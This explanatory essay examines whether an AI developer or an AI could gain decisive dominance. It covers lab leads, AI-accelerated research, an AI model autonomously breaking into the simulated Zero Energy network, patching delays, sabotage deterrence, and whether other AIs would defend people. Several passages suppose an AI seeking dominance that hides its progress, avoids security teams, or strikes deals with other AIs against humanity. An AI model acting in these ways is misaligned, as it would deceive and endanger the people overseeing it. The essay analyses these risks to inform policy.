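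Companies keep many of their methods secret. When the independent evaluator METR studied how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It told METR the removals were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

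A large lead can also provoke rivals. A government that expects to fall five years behind has a strong reason to steal the technology, join a coalition or attack, while one whose companies are only a month behind can wait. Kokotajlo doubts that coalitions would work well, because he thinks AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would be another project that might gain a decisive advantage.

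### Who was ahead in November 2026

The three leading American developers were very close together in late 2026. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index, whose top score had been rising by about 14 points a year. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. GPT-6 Astra had scored 169, so Google was less than three months behind at that rate.

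Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it scored 174, according to the newsletter's issue of 11 November. Six days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had been testing a pre-release version of that model since 10 November. So Anthropic may never have been ahead of OpenAI in what it could build, even though it released its model first.

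Google caught up quickly. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives the Google model of that name 53 points on Artificial Analysis' own index. That was level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous large model, released more than seven months earlier. Artificial Analysis' later articles report that Google took first place on 28 October with Gemini 4 Carbon, which was open only to selected users. By 18 November, Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, was third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

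Anyone can download and run open-weight models. The best of these scored about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models had six or seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart. The closed models' lead is short, though longer than any of the three companies had over the others.

A three-month lead would be worth ten years of progress at the old rate only if progress became 40 times as fast. In the Gulf War, the gap between the two sides' weapons was about ten years at its smallest. But an index of AI ability doesn't measure weapons, so a company with that lead would still have to turn it into military technology.

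The gap may also be larger than public models show. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out that companies have stronger internal models, and that the recent acceleration shows up only when the data include them. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build better AI.) Kokotajlo expected leading companies to "go quiet" as they began to hoard their results. If one did, outsiders might learn very late that it was far ahead.

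### Ten times the researcher, twice the progress

After an 11-week investigation of Anthropic that included interviews with about 15 employees, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year.

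Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that researchers must have sped up far more than twofold. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

1. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods supplied two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.
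2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and experiments don't speed up, researchers must work 3² = 9 times as fast to improve methods three times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 4 to 9.
3. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. That brings the necessary figure to perhaps 10.

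Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, close to Cotra's result. On these rough figures, researchers who get ten times as much done produce only twice the progress. Cotra does not find this reassuring, because if each improvement in AI speeds up the next, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had said that such figures would probably rise faster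 than research as a whole, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its progress in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually good score to more computing power and organisational investment. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

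AI may have begun to help more between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have used "self-improvement" for assistance that the earlier report didn't count as a speed-up. Either way, Google reached the front in October without reporting any significant speed-up from AI. A rival with enough chips can evidently close a gap of some months even if the leader's research is going faster, but it is much less clear that the rival could catch a leader whose research is going ten times as fast.

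### Breaking into Zero Energy

Computer networks are the best place to see how AI changes attack and defence, because both sides can use the latest models immediately, without building factories first.

AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's earlier test networks contained a deliberate weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy did not. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in without human help in every completed run.

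| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A model had first completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the new simulation "to hold for a lot longer".

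Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes three conditions that helped the attacker: AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of safeguards matters a lot for judging what the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra, but hardly at all for judging an AI seeking dominance, since such an AI would not restrain itself. The other two conditions matter much more for judging that kind of AI. A security team might have noticed an intruder during those 15 hours and disconnected it.

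Real systems can also be harder to break into. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any rated elite, the top category.

### Forty-five minutes to write a repair

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, and they have some advantages over attackers. They can read all their own code, test it openly, and shut out attackers they notice. In the long run, making flaws easier to find may help defenders more than attackers, because attackers can't use a flaw that has been repaired everywhere.

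Automated software repair was already quick in 2025. In the final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, seven automated systems searched widely used software in which the organisers had hidden 70 flaws. Together they found 54 and repaired 43, taking an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair.

Installing repairs takes far longer. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, once repairs were available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the serious flaws on a US government list of those that attackers already use. Google's security firm Mandiant found that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2018–19, but only five in 2023. The Slammer worm of 2003 used a flaw for which Microsoft had released a repair six months earlier.

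Companies delay software repairs partly because an update can break something else, and stopping a power station or a hospital system to install one is expensive. AI could shorten the testing, but someone still has to agree to the interruption. Some industrial equipment goes for years without an update. An attacker that thinks faster gains from every delay, so AI seems likely to help attackers more than defenders at first, even if it eventually makes software much safer.

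Open-weight models trail the best closed models in cybersecurity by six or seven months, which gives defenders some time to search their systems with the closed models before anyone can download an equally capable model to attack them with. At the pace Verizon reported, a typical organisation would fix about half of the serious flaws in the first two of those months. But if the most capable AI were itself the attacker, and its developers had kept it secret, defenders would have no such time to prepare.

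### Wonder weapons and sabotage

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, the American research institute, say the first problem is that AI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that gives whoever has it first a decisive advantage. Their example is an AI so good at finding weaknesses in an enemy's networks that it could launch a "splendid first cyber strike", leaving the enemy unable to strike back through its own computers. They say governments should prepare for this, but they don't predict that it will happen.

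Even a perfect cyber strike might not give a country dominance over a nuclear power. Missile submarines at sea are hard to find and have little contact with outside networks, so the attacker would also need a way to locate them or to stop their missiles. The United States did not dominate the Soviet Union even in the four years after 1945 when the Soviets had no atomic bomb. An AI has no cities to lose, but a nuclear war could destroy the power stations and chip plants it depends on.

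Rivals might act before such a weapon appears. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that states would sabotage any rival that seemed close to dominance through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state could start by spying, then secretly tamper with a rival's training runs or attack its power supply, and finally bomb its data centres. The paper argues that this threat already exists and could stop anyone from racing to superintelligence alone.

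Faster progress would make sabotage more effective, for the same reason it would make a lead more valuable. If AI research were moving at ten times the old rate, a three-month interruption would make the leader lose progress that would once have taken two and a half years, and would halve a six-month lead. The Stuxnet worm destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around the end of 2009, and Iran replaced them within months. A delay that short mattered little to a nuclear programme that lasted decades, but it could decide a race between AI developers.

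The main difficulty is knowing when to act. Spy satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't show that the researchers inside have found a much better way to train models. METR had Anthropic's cooperation and deep access to internal data, and its estimate of the speed-up still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less. It might attack a project that was far from dominance, or do nothing about one that was weeks away from it.

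Sabotage also differs from nuclear deterrence because the threatened country has to attack first, whereas under mutual assured destruction it can wait until the other side attacks. Its target would be a rival that has not attacked anyone and might have nuclear weapons. Leaders might well hesitate for longer than the lead lasts, especially if an AI disguised its progress as ordinary commercial work.

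### Whose side would the other AIs take?

Other AIs might react quickly enough to protect people where governments could not, but Bensinger doubts that people could rely on them. If developers can't reliably give AIs the goals they intend, the weaker AIs may care no more about people than the strongest one does. They could then expect to gain more by making a deal with the strongest AI, which is likely to win, than by defending people.

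Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He expects that twenty superintelligences with different aims would cooperate with one another but not with humanity. They might be able to tell which promises to trust by checking each other's code, but people couldn't check that code or make promises that an AI could verify.

Powerful parties can cooperate at a weaker party's expense without liking or much trusting each other. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, for example, European governments that distrusted one another agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African government took part.

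But an alliance with the strongest side is dangerous for its other members. An AI that helped a stronger one defeat humanity would then have to face it without human help. The Tlaxcalans helped the Spanish defeat the Mexica, then came under Spanish rule themselves. Weaker states have often joined forces against the strongest to avoid this danger. Inspecting the stronger AI's code might not reveal whether it would turn on its ally, because nobody can yet reliably read a large model's intentions from the billions of numbers that make it up, and an AI might not be able to do this for a rival as complicated as itself.

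People could also offer an AI ally their labour, which would be valuable until robots replaced them. Other AIs might protect people because their developers had succeeded in making them want to, or because reporting a dangerous AI was part of their job.

However, there may be fewer independent defenders than it seems. Millions of AIs could be guarding computer networks and still be copies of three or four models. If the dangerous AI were a version of one of those models, a large fraction of the guards might have the same aims or blind spots. Buying security from several developers would reduce this risk, unless they had all trained their models in much the same way.

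Siam fared better than the African kingdoms. Britain held Burma to its west and France held Indochina to its east, and in 1896 the two agreed to leave the centre of the country alone, largely because neither wanted the other to have it. Siam kept its own king and government, but between 1893 and 1909 it gave up Laos, western Cambodia and four Malay states. The rivalry between these stronger powers preserved Siam's independence only because neither was strong enough to ignore the other.
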